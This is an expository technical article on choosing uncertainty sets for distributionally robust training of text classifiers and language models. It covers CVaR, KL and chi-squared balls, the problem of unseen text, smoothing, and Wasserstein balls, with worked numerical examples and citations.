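# Specifying uncertainty sets for distributionally robust training on text

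## What an uncertainty set is and what it must contain

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training a statistical model whose future data may differ from its training data. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error on the training examples. DRO starts with a collection of probability distributions that the future data might follow, and looks for the model whose average error on the worst of them is smallest. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this collection the uncertainty set, while operations researchers, who had the idea first, call it the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

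Text changes with dialect, platform and year, and models trained on one kind of text can fail badly on another. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, cites a translation system that turned a dialectal "good morning" into "attack them". Anyone using DRO to guard against such failures must specify in advance an uncertainty set, which is the set of changes to guard against.

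### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for its loss on an input $x$ whose recorded output is $y$: a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Given $n$ training examples, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train, solves

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

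For text, an "example" is usually either a labelled passage, as in classification, or an unlabelled sentence or document, as in language modelling. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, includes CivilComments, a set of 448,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. In language modelling there is no label $y$, and the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. A distribution over labelled passages can therefore shift in its passages, its labels, or both, while a distribution over unlabelled text can shift only in the text.

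ERM assumes that the training examples and the examples the model is later used on are drawn from the same distribution $p$. When the later examples come from another distribution, the model can do poorly on them despite a low average loss. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured this with perplexity, a transform of the average loss per word for which lower is better. A language model trained on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews. Training on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% newswire raised that perplexity to 43. Both training sets contained 500,000 Yelp sentences, so the added newswire caused the increase. Minimizing the average loss favored fitting the common text at the expense of the rare text.

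DRO replaces the average under $p$ with the largest average over an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}$ means the average over examples drawn from $q$. Researchers call the maximising side the adversary and picture it as a second player who picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which the current model performs worst. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the adversary has nothing to choose between and the problem reduces to ERM.

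What this buys is a bound. Suppose the test distribution $q^{\text{test}}$, the one the model will actually face, lies somewhere in $\mathcal{Q}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q^{\text{test}}}[\ell_\theta] \;\le\; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_\theta],$$

simply because a maximum is at least as large as every item it ranges over. The right-hand side does not depend on knowing which member $q^{\text{test}}$ is, and so training can push it down without any data from the test distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the DRO solution has the smallest bound of this kind that any model can offer. They also note a limit that is easy to forget. On a test distribution that is in the set but is not the worst case, nothing guarantees that the robust model beats ERM. And for a test distribution outside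 $\mathcal{Q}$ the inequality gives no protection at all.

### Weights on examples

Most sets for text work by changing how much each training example counts. The tool is the likelihood ratio $q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, which tells how much more common an example is under $q$ than under $p$. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, state the identity on which these methods rely:

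$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell_\theta(x,y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

If restaurant reviews make up 10% of the training text and 30% of the test text, each restaurant review gets a weight of 3, and everything else gets 70/90, or about 0.78. The weights must average to 1 over the training data, because otherwise the adversary could raise the loss just by counting every example twice.

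The identity holds only if the support of $q$, the set of texts to which it gives positive probability, lies inside the support of $p$. Where $p$ is zero, multiplying it by a weight still gives zero. The condition seems mild for the process that produced a large corpus, since that process could have produced almost any sentence. It is much stricter for the $n$ texts used in training, because every other text has probability zero in that sample. Oren and colleagues require overlap between the distributions, but the test sentences themselves need not appear in the training data. A new restaurant review counts as covered if the training reviews represent its kind well enough to stand in for it.

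Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, shows such weights at work. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average loss on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Take ten comments on which a model has these losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 2.0, 3.0

The ten losses sum to 7.0, so the average that ERM minimises is 0.7. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is the average of the worst two, 2.5. Equivalently, the adversary may multiply any example's weight by at most $1/\alpha = 5$. Each comment starts with a weight of 1/10, so the two worst rise to 1/2 each and the other eight drop to zero. When $\alpha n$ is not a whole number, the last example gets whatever weight is left. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the cap is 4, so the two worst comments get 0.4 each, one comment with loss 0.4 gets the remaining 0.2, and CVaR is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.08 = 2.08. At $\alpha = 1$ the cap is 1, so the weights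 cannot change and CVaR equals the plain average.

A second model with a loss of 1.0 on all ten comments would be worse than the first under ERM (1.0 versus 0.7) but better under CVaR at 0.2 (1.0 versus 2.5).

The corresponding uncertainty set contains every $q$ with $\alpha\,q(x,y) \le p(x,y)$ for all examples. Equivalently, $p$ must be a mixture of $q$, with weight $\alpha$, and some other distribution. Duchi and Namkoong interpret this set as all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, and nobody has to name these subpopulations. In the example, if the test data consist of comments like the seventh and the ninth in equal parts, the first model's loss is 1.2, which is below the bound of 2.5.

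### Two demands on the set

Michel and colleagues put two conditions on $\mathcal{Q}$. It must cover the test distributions that matter, and it must not be so pessimistic that no single model can have a low loss on every distribution in it. The first condition follows directly from the bound. The second gets less attention, and large, generic sets tend to fail it.

Michel's thesis gives an extreme example of the problem, in which $\mathcal{Q}$ contains two distributions over the same comments, one with correct labels and one with every label flipped. A model that gives probability $c$ to the correct label has loss $-\log c$ on the first distribution and $-\log(1-c)$ on the second, and the larger of the two is smallest at $c = 1/2$. The robust solution therefore gives each label probability 1/2 on every comment, for a loss of 0.69. The bound holds but is useless, and the model has learned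 nothing about toxicity.

Less contrived sets can also be too broad. Oren and colleagues consider treating each training sentence as its own distribution to guarantee low loss everywhere, but reject this because the worst case would always be a single sentence. CVaR at a small level comes close to the same result. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) warns that sets allowing any change in the joint distribution of text and label may be overly conservative. One remedy is to hold part of the distribution constant. The method in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) lets the inputs shift but fixes the relation between input and label, which rules out the flipped labels.

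The two demands conflict because adding distributions to a set can only help coverage and can only raise the worst-case loss. Choosing the set's size is not enough to resolve this conflict, because sets of similar size can contain quite different distributions. Dong (2026) writes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the ambiguity set, "not only its radius, defines the protected shift."

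### Writing down the feared change

It therefore makes sense to describe the change in plain words before choosing a formula. A usable description specifies what may change, by how much, and what stays the same. For example, comments that mention religion may grow from 5% to 20% of the data, while the way people write them and the rules for labelling them stay the same. The likelihood ratio for these comments is 4, so CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ covers the change. But the CVaR set also allows all the weight to fall on any quarter of the data, including the quarter with the most garbled or mislabelled comments, and the adversary will choose whichever quarter has the highest loss. A set in which only the share of comments that mention religion may vary covers the same change and allows far fewer others.

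Some recent work proceeds this way. *RobustDebias* (2026), which aims to reduce social bias in language models, first names subpopulations, such as sentences with gendered language or religious terms, and then lets $\mathcal{Q}$ consist of mixtures of them. *TPO* (2026), which tunes language models on human preferences between pairs of answers, sets a separate constraint on each of three things that may shift: the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and the preferences people express. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that when the direction of a shift is known but its magnitude is sufficiently unclear, a relative of DRO called robust satisficing may be preferable. Robust satisficing sets a target loss and limits how fast the loss may exceed it as the shift grows.

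The textbook categories of shift are of limited help in choosing an uncertainty set. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides shifts into covariate shift (the inputs change), label shift (the proportions of the labels change) and concept shift (the relation between input and label changes). It matters more whether the training data already contain examples that could represent the new distribution, and four kinds of change are worth distinguishing on that basis.

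**New proportions of familiar text.** In subpopulation shift, Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as a mixture of domains, $\sum_d w_d P_d$, and the test distribution as the same domains with different weights. Reweighting each domain by the ratio of its new weight to its old one expresses this shift exactly. Such changes can be large. The United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that requests for information grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages by June 2025, while writing tasks fell from 36% to 24%. The ratios are 1.7 and 0.67, and a CVaR set with $\alpha$ at 0.58 or below contains both changes, provided that the distribution of messages within each category stayed the same. The mix can also change quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common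 tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. Label shift, such as a change in the share of toxic comments, is also a change of proportions.

**Familiar content in new wording.** A translation system trained mostly on news may have to handle social-media posts full of typos and slang, or a user may ask a well-known question in unusual words. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in six benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and on each one, most of the models lost accuracy. This is covariate shift, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines as new inputs under an unchanged relation between input and label. Many changes of proportion are also covariate shift, and weights on the training examples can represent those by, for example, raising the share of slang already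 in the corpus. But weights cannot add a paraphrase that nobody collected. A Wasserstein ball, a set that lets probability move from one text to another, can in principle include new wordings, but only with a sensible measure of the distance between texts.

**Changed labels for the same text.** Michel's example is the word "queer", which is an insult from some speakers and a plain self-description from others. Reweighting can express such a change only if the data contain both labels for similar comments. Suppose 90 of 100 comments with the word are labelled "toxic", and the model will serve a community in which the proportions are reversed. Giving each of the 10 non-toxic comments a weight of 9 and each of the 90 toxic ones a weight of 1/9 reproduces those proportions, but no weights could if all 100 were labelled toxic. The set can also allow the labels themselves to change. *Lightweight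 Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), again on human preferences, lets the adversary alter which of two answers people prefer but not the prompts or answers. But if the set includes both communities and the model is given only the words, the second demand fails much as it did with the flipped labels, so the model also needs information about who is speaking.

Deliberately harmful inputs are texts that a person has found or written to make the model fail, for instance by altering a few characters so that an abusive comment gets past a toxicity filter. The adversary in DRO is different from this attacker. It is a maximisation over a fixed set, and in a reweighting method it can only pick among texts already in the training data. An attacker can write new texts, even after training and with access to the finished model. Reweighting can put more emphasis on recorded attacks, which turns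 part of the problem into one of proportions, but unrecorded attacks stay outside the support.

The borders between these kinds are not sharp. Koh and colleagues point out that a test domain may be present in training at a very low frequency. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of 10,000 training comments and 10% of the test data, each comment in that dialect needs a weight of 100, and ten comments carry a tenth of the total weight in the loss. This is formally a change of proportions, but ten comments are little data from which to learn a dialect, and collecting more would probably help more than any choice of uncertainty set.

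With some labelled examples from the new setting, a developer can measure which kind of change is doing the harm. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, train a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones and treat the inputs that it cannot confidently place as common to both. Call the distribution of these shared inputs $S$, and let $R_p(x)$ and $R_q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ under the old and the new labels. The rise in loss then splits into three parts:

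$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_p]-\mathbb{E}_p[R_p]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_q-R_p]}_{\text{changed labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R_q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

When the first part dominates, reweighting the existing data may be enough. When the second part is large, the remedy is new labels or more information in the input, and when the third is large, it is new examples. Cai and colleagues tested the method on census tables and satellite images, not on text, and they caution that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary. The second part is zero for an unlabelled corpus, because the loss depends only on the text.

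## Why f-divergence balls fit text poorly

The best-studied uncertainty sets contain every reweighting of the training data that stays within a fixed distance of the original weights. An f-divergence supplies the distance. Duchi and Namkoong define it as

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. If $q$ equals $p$, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. It grows as the ratios spread away from 1. The f-divergence ball of radius $\rho$ contains every $q$ with $D_f(q\,\|\,p)\le\rho$.

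Two choices of $f$ are especially common. The function $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, measured in nats. The function $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Kuhn and colleagues leave out the factor ½, so the radius of the same ball can differ by a factor of two between papers.

### The worst-case weights

The weights are easiest to derive when the adversary pays for divergence instead of facing a hard limit. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ and $q_i$ its new weight, with $1/n$ as the old one. Under a KL penalty the adversary solves

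$$\max_{q}\;\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i q_i=1,$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is the price of one nat. At the maximum, the derivative $\ell_i-\tau\log(nq_i)-\tau$ must have the same value for every example. So $\log q_i$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant, and

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/\tau)}.$$

A high temperature leaves the weights almost equal, and a low one concentrates them on the largest losses. Zou, Perlaza and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalization Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms via the Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure* that the worst distribution in a KL ball, if one exists, has this same form, with the temperature set so that the divergence equals the ball's radius.

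In language modelling the loss is $-\log p_\theta(x)$, so the weight is proportional to $p_\theta(x)^{-1/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$, if the model gives one sentence a thousandth of the probability of another, the less probable sentence gets a thousand times the weight. Long sentences have low probabilities because they contain many words, so they would get nearly all the weight unless the developer divides each loss by the sentence's length.

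The Cressie–Read family covers both divergences and CVaR. Its functions are $f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$, with chi-squared at $k=2$ and KL in the limit as $k$ falls to 1. For $k>1$, Duchi and Namkoong replace the maximisation over all $q$ with a minimisation over a single number $\eta$:

$$\max_{D_{f_k}(q\|p)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_\theta]\;=\;\min_{\eta}\Big\{\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\ell_\theta-\eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}.$$

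$(u)_+$ is $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise, so losses below the threshold $\eta$ do not count. Above it, an example's worst-case weight is proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+^{k_*-1}$. For chi-squared, this weight rises linearly with the loss. As $k$ goes to infinity, $k_*$ goes to 1, and for the matching radius the right-hand side becomes the dual form of CVaR, $\min_\eta\{\alpha^{-1}\mathbb{E}_p[(\ell_\theta-\eta)_+]+\eta\}$.

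The ten comments from the earlier CVaR example, whose losses range from 0.1 to 3.0 and average 0.7, show the difference. Each set below is just large enough to contain every distribution that splits its weight equally between two comments.

| Uncertainty set | Weight on loss 3.0 | Weight on loss 2.0 | Weight on the other eight | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
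| Chi-squared, radius 2 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 2.56 |
| KL, radius $\log 5\approx1.61$ | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.73 |

All three cover the same pairs, but the KL ball lets the adversary put four fifths of the weight on a single comment.

### Text that the corpus does not contain

If $q$ gives positive probability to a text that has probability zero under $p$, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite. One new sentence in a test set therefore puts that test set outside every ball around the training sample.

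Most sentences in new text do not appear in the training text. In test text from WikiText-103, a corpus of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, 6% of two-word sequences and 31% of three-word sequences were absent from the training text, according to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). Long sequences are still mostly new when the training corpus is much larger. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and searched it for sequences from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection. About 5% of two-token sequences were absent from the Pile, as were 98% of ten-token sequences and nearly all 100-token sequences.

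Merrill and colleagues ran the same search on documents held out from the Pile, cut to 1,000 tokens. Only 2.4% had an exact match in the training part, and they attributed such long matches to duplicated text. If we compare whole documents, the held-out part of a corpus is therefore at infinite KL distance from the training part, even though there is no distribution shift.

The theory handles this as it did the new restaurant review earlier, by letting training sentences of the same kind stand in for a new sentence. Duchi and Namkoong define the ball around the distribution that produced the data and use the sample only to estimate the worst-case loss. Under their conditions, the estimation error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for $k\ge2$ and as $n^{-1/k_*}$ for smaller $k$. At $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times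 for $k\ge2$.

Large neural networks weaken this answer because they can fit every training example. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) notes, citing earlier work, that the average and worst-case training losses are then both zero. Reweighting the examples therefore doesn't change the loss, and the training losses no longer show which kinds of text the model handles badly.

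One could also choose a divergence that stays finite outside the support. Kuhn and colleagues list several, including KL with its arguments exchanged and the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Most researchers who use these divergences add the support restriction back as a separate constraint. Without it, the adversary in a total variation ball of radius $r$ may move a share $r$ of the probability to any string. A language model divides a total probability of 1 among infinitely many strings, so some have probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and the worst-case loss is infinite.

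*Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2026) studies the same penalty on distributions over models instead of data. Under mild conditions, the solution has exactly the same support as the reference distribution for every choice of $f$.

### What smoothing adds

The problem of unseen text predates neural language models. An n-gram model predicts each word from the $n-1$ words before it by counting how often it followed them in the corpus. A word that never followed them gets probability zero, so the loss is infinite if it does so in new text. Laplace smoothing avoids this by replacing the observed share $\hat p_j$ of category $j$ with $(\hat p_j+c)/(1+mc)$, where $m$ is the number of categories and $c$ is a small positive constant.

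Back-off shortens the context instead. A recent version in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) takes the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and computes how often the next word followed it there. A word that never followed that run still gets zero probability, which is why older back-off methods set some probability aside for such words.

Both techniques assign probabilities to the next word, which comes from a finite vocabulary, so the probability of a new sentence is a product of probabilities for familiar fragments. An f-divergence ball over whole texts can't make use of fragments, because each sentence is treated as a unit that is either in the sample or not.

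Izunaga, Kurihara and colleagues (2025), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Distributionally Robust Optimization with q-Norm Ambiguity Sets*, connect smoothing to DRO directly. Their uncertainty set limits differences between probabilities instead of ratios:

$$\mathcal{U}_q(\hat p,\varepsilon)=\Big\{p:\;\Big(\sum_j|p_j-\hat p_j|^q\Big)^{1/q}\le\varepsilon\Big\},$$

where $p$ ranges over probability distributions on a fixed list of categories and $q$ is now an exponent of at least 1, with the largest single difference as the limiting case. Since $p_j-\hat p_j$ is finite even when $\hat p_j$ is zero, the adversary can give weight to a category that nobody observed. An estimate $x$ with $x_j=0$ there would have infinite loss, so the robust estimate must be positive everywhere.

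In an example from Izunaga and colleagues, five categories have observed shares of 0, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40. With $q=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the robust estimate is 0.134, 0.179, 0.179, 0.233 and 0.274. The unseen category gains probability, while the two most common ones lose it. They also prove that the method is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus a penalty on how far the losses $-\log x_j$ lie from a common baseline.

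The method was tested on lists of four and five categories, and it would be hard to carry over to sentences because strings of ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 make about $10^{47}$ categories. The method also satisfies an axiom called Symmetry, under which categories with equal counts get equal probabilities. That is reasonable for a handful of categories, but a plausible sentence and a random string of words both have a count of zero, and a useful uncertainty set for text has to treat them differently.

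### Equal distances for unequal texts

Most reweighting methods work within the limit on support and are designed only for new proportions of familiar text. Even then, f-divergences fit poorly because they depend only on how large the likelihood ratios are and how often each size occurs. If two comments start with equal weights, swapping their new weights leaves the divergence unchanged, whatever the comments contain.

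Consider a test distribution that is uniform on some subset holding a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. The ratio is $1/\alpha$ inside the subset and 0 outside. The KL divergence is therefore $\log(1/\alpha)$, and the chi-squared divergence is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\alpha\big(\tfrac1\alpha-1\big)^2+(1-\alpha)\Big]=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac1\alpha-1\big).$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ these distances are $\log20\approx3.0$ nats and 9.5. Every subset with 5% of the data lies at exactly these distances, whether it is a dialect, a topic, comments posted on Tuesdays, or garbled and mislabelled text. In a corpus of 1,000 comments, a ball that includes a 50-comment dialect also includes about $10^{85}$ other subsets of 50.

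Published rules for the radius make the ball larger still. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) sets the chi-squared radius to $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$, which is 180.5 for groups of 5%. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) gives the same rule without the factor ½. Both radii suffice for the guarantee, but a radius of 9.5 is enough. If no likelihood ratio exceeds 20, the average squared ratio is at most 20, so the divergence is at most $\tfrac12(20-1)$. A ball of radius 180.5 admits every subset with at least 1/362 of the data, or 0.28%, so a developer who wants to protect groups of 5% trains against groups eighteen times smaller. For the ten comments above, with $\alpha=0.2$, the rule gives a radius of 8. The adversary can then put all the weight on the worst comment, because doing so gives a divergence of only 4.5.

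This indifference to content also makes these sets attractive. With a suitable radius, KL and chi-squared balls share CVaR's guarantee for every subpopulation above a chosen size, and nobody has to specify the groups. This is useful when nobody recorded who wrote a text or the law forbids collecting such data. In one stylised example, Duchi and Namkoong estimate a single mean for several populations with different true means but the same noise. As $\alpha$ falls to zero, the CVaR estimate approaches the one that is best for the worst-off population, without using any information about which population each observation comes from.

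According to *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, the bound is tighter when losses vary much more between groups than within them. Losses on text tend to vary more within groups than between them, since any dialect or topic contains both stock phrases and sentences that no model could predict.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 comments are in a dialect on which the model's average loss is 1, and 60 others are so garbled that their loss stays at 4 whatever the model does. CVaR at 0.05, the average loss on the worst 5% of comments, is then 4. This is a valid upper bound on the dialect's average loss, but all the weight goes to garbled comments, so training ignores the dialect. Oren and colleagues trained language models with CVaR over single sentences and got perplexities above 80. *DORO* attributes much of DRO's poor and unstable performance to outliers such as wrong labels.

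### The ordinary classifier wins again

Classifiers pose a further problem, even with clean data. Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the average of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that under this loss, the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball increases with the ordinary error rate. The classifier with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so DRO selects the same classifier as ERM.

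Under zero-one loss, every mistake has the same loss, so the adversary can only raise the error by shifting weight from right predictions to wrong ones, and how much it can raise it depends on how many wrong ones there are. *Boosted CVaR Classification* gives a short proof for CVaR. With an error rate of $e$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data contains as many mistakes as will fit, so the worst-case error is $\min(1,e/\alpha)$.

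Suppose one toxicity classifier is wrong on 10% of comments, exactly those in one dialect, and another is wrong on 12%, spread evenly over all groups. With $\alpha=0.2$, their worst-case errors are 50% and 60%, so the CVaR criterion prefers the first, although it fails on every comment in the dialect.

The strict relation holds only while the worst-case error is below 1. Classifiers that reach 1 are all tied on this criterion. For the CVaR, chi-squared and KL sets that just admit every 5% subset, this happens at an ordinary error rate of 5%, which many toxicity classifiers exceed. While the relation holds, a developer who chooses the regularisation strength by worst-case error over such a ball will choose the value with the lowest ordinary error.

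Training does not use the 0-1 loss, because it has no useful gradient. It uses a surrogate, such as the usual log-probability loss, also called cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues extend the result to surrogates in two ways:

- With a differentiable $f$, knowledge of the true distribution and a model class that contains every possible function, training on a common surrogate over the ball leads to the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, at least on all inputs to which the worst case gives weight. The result covers the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses.
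- With finite data and a limited model that outputs a single number, any stationary point of DRO (a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to examples the model already gets wrong.

The second result is weaker than the first because a steeper loss can produce a different classifier, so DRO and ERM need not agree in practice. Hu and colleagues argue that this difference helps little, since the steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and still aims at accuracy on the training distribution. Their argument does not apply to language models that developers judge by perplexity, because training and evaluation then use the same loss. Hu and colleagues likewise accept that DRO may make regression more robust, but they warn that outliers remain a danger.

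The theorem does not apply to randomised classifiers. *Boosted CVaR Classification* describes five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. Each classifier alone has a worst-case error of 100% at $\alpha=0.1$. If the system picks one of the five at random for each input, no example has an expected error above 20%, so the worst-case error falls to 20% while average accuracy stays at 90%.

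Hu and colleagues' proofs rely on the adversary setting each example's weight independently. To prevent this, they ask the user to sort the training data into categories, for example by label, source or date. All examples in a category share one weight, so only the categories' proportions can change (subpopulation shift), and the f-divergence limits how much. Under a KL limit, a category's weight grows exponentially with its average loss, by the same derivation as for single examples. The theorem no longer applies, because two classifiers with the same number of mistakes can have different worst cases, depending on which categories contain the mistakes.

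Hu and colleagues tried this with linear models on eight datasets, including 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet posts. They merged its newsgroups into seven classes and kept the original newsgroups as categories. For each method, they measured the ordinary error and the error on the worst mixture of newsgroups within a KL radius of 0.5. ERM had an ordinary error of 19.0% and a worst-mixture error of 35.6%. DRO with free weights was worse on both, at 20.6% and 37.8%. DRO with one weight per newsgroup raised the ordinary error to 23.3% but cut the worst-mixture error to 31.1%. This last method had an advantage because it trained on the same family of shifts used to measure the worst-mixture error, and it required posts that someone had already sorted.

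## Why Wasserstein balls fit text poorly

The adversary in an f-divergence ball can only change how much each training text counts. In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can also replace a text with a different one, with a penalty that depends on how far apart the two texts are. The developer sets this penalty by choosing the ground cost $c(x,z)$, which is zero when $x$ and $z$ are the same text.

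A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much probability moves from each text $x$ to each text $z$. The optimal transport cost between two distributions is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$D_c(p,q)\;=\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi(p,q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\big[c(x,z)\big],$$

where $\Pi(p,q)$ contains every plan that starts from $p$ and ends at $q$. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare this to reshaping one pile of dirt into another. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every $q$ with $D_c(\hat p,q)\le\varepsilon$, where $\hat p$ gives equal weight to each training text. When $c$ is itself a distance, $D_c$ is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. Type 2 uses the squared distance as the cost and takes the square root of the result.

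The radius limits only the average transport cost. If that cost is the number of changed words, a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary change one word in 10% of the texts or ten words in 1% of them.

Wasserstein balls are attractive because, unlike KL balls, they can include distributions that give weight to texts nobody collected. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, show that a large enough Wasserstein ball around the sample contains, with high confidence, the distribution that produced the sample, even when that distribution is continuous.

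### How the adversary moves a text

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but a duality theorem splits the problem into one search per training example. In the form given by Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{D_c(\hat p,q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_\theta]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_z\big[\ell_\theta(z)-\lambda\,c(x_i,z)\big]\Big\}.$$

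The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport distance. For a given $\lambda$, the adversary moves each example to the text that maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the distance. Suppose a comment has loss 0.5, its worst one-word variant has loss 1.5 and its worst five-word variant has loss 3.0. At $\lambda = 2$, the adversary leaves the comment unchanged. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it picks the one-word variant, with a penalised loss of 1.0, and at $\lambda = 0.2$ it picks the five-word variant, with a penalised loss of 2.0. Minimising over $\lambda$ finds the value at which the adversary uses its whole transport budget.

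The same theory links Wasserstein DRO to regularisation, the practice of adding a penalty to the loss to keep a model simple. Kuhn and colleagues show in their 2019 tutorial that

$$\max_{D_c(\hat p,q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_\theta]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\theta(x_i)\;+\;\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_\theta)$$

for type 1, where $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell_\theta)$ is the steepest slope of the loss, the largest change in loss per unit of distance. For linear classifiers with fixed labels and inputs that can be any vector, the two sides are equal under the usual losses, and the last term becomes the familiar penalty on large weights. For type 2 and smooth losses, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, obtains a penalty on the average size of the loss gradient, up to an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

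If distance means the number of changed words, the steepest slope is the largest change in loss that changing one word can cause. Penalizing this slope is useful when the change is a typo, but the penalty also discourages the model from changing its prediction when "not" is added, even though the prediction should change.

### One word that reverses the meaning

Blanchet and colleagues' theorem holds for almost any ground cost that is zero between identical texts, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Yet only the ground cost can distinguish plausible changes to a text from absurd ones. For example, a ground cost of 1 between any two different texts turns the Wasserstein ball into the total variation ball, which lets the adversary move probability to any string.

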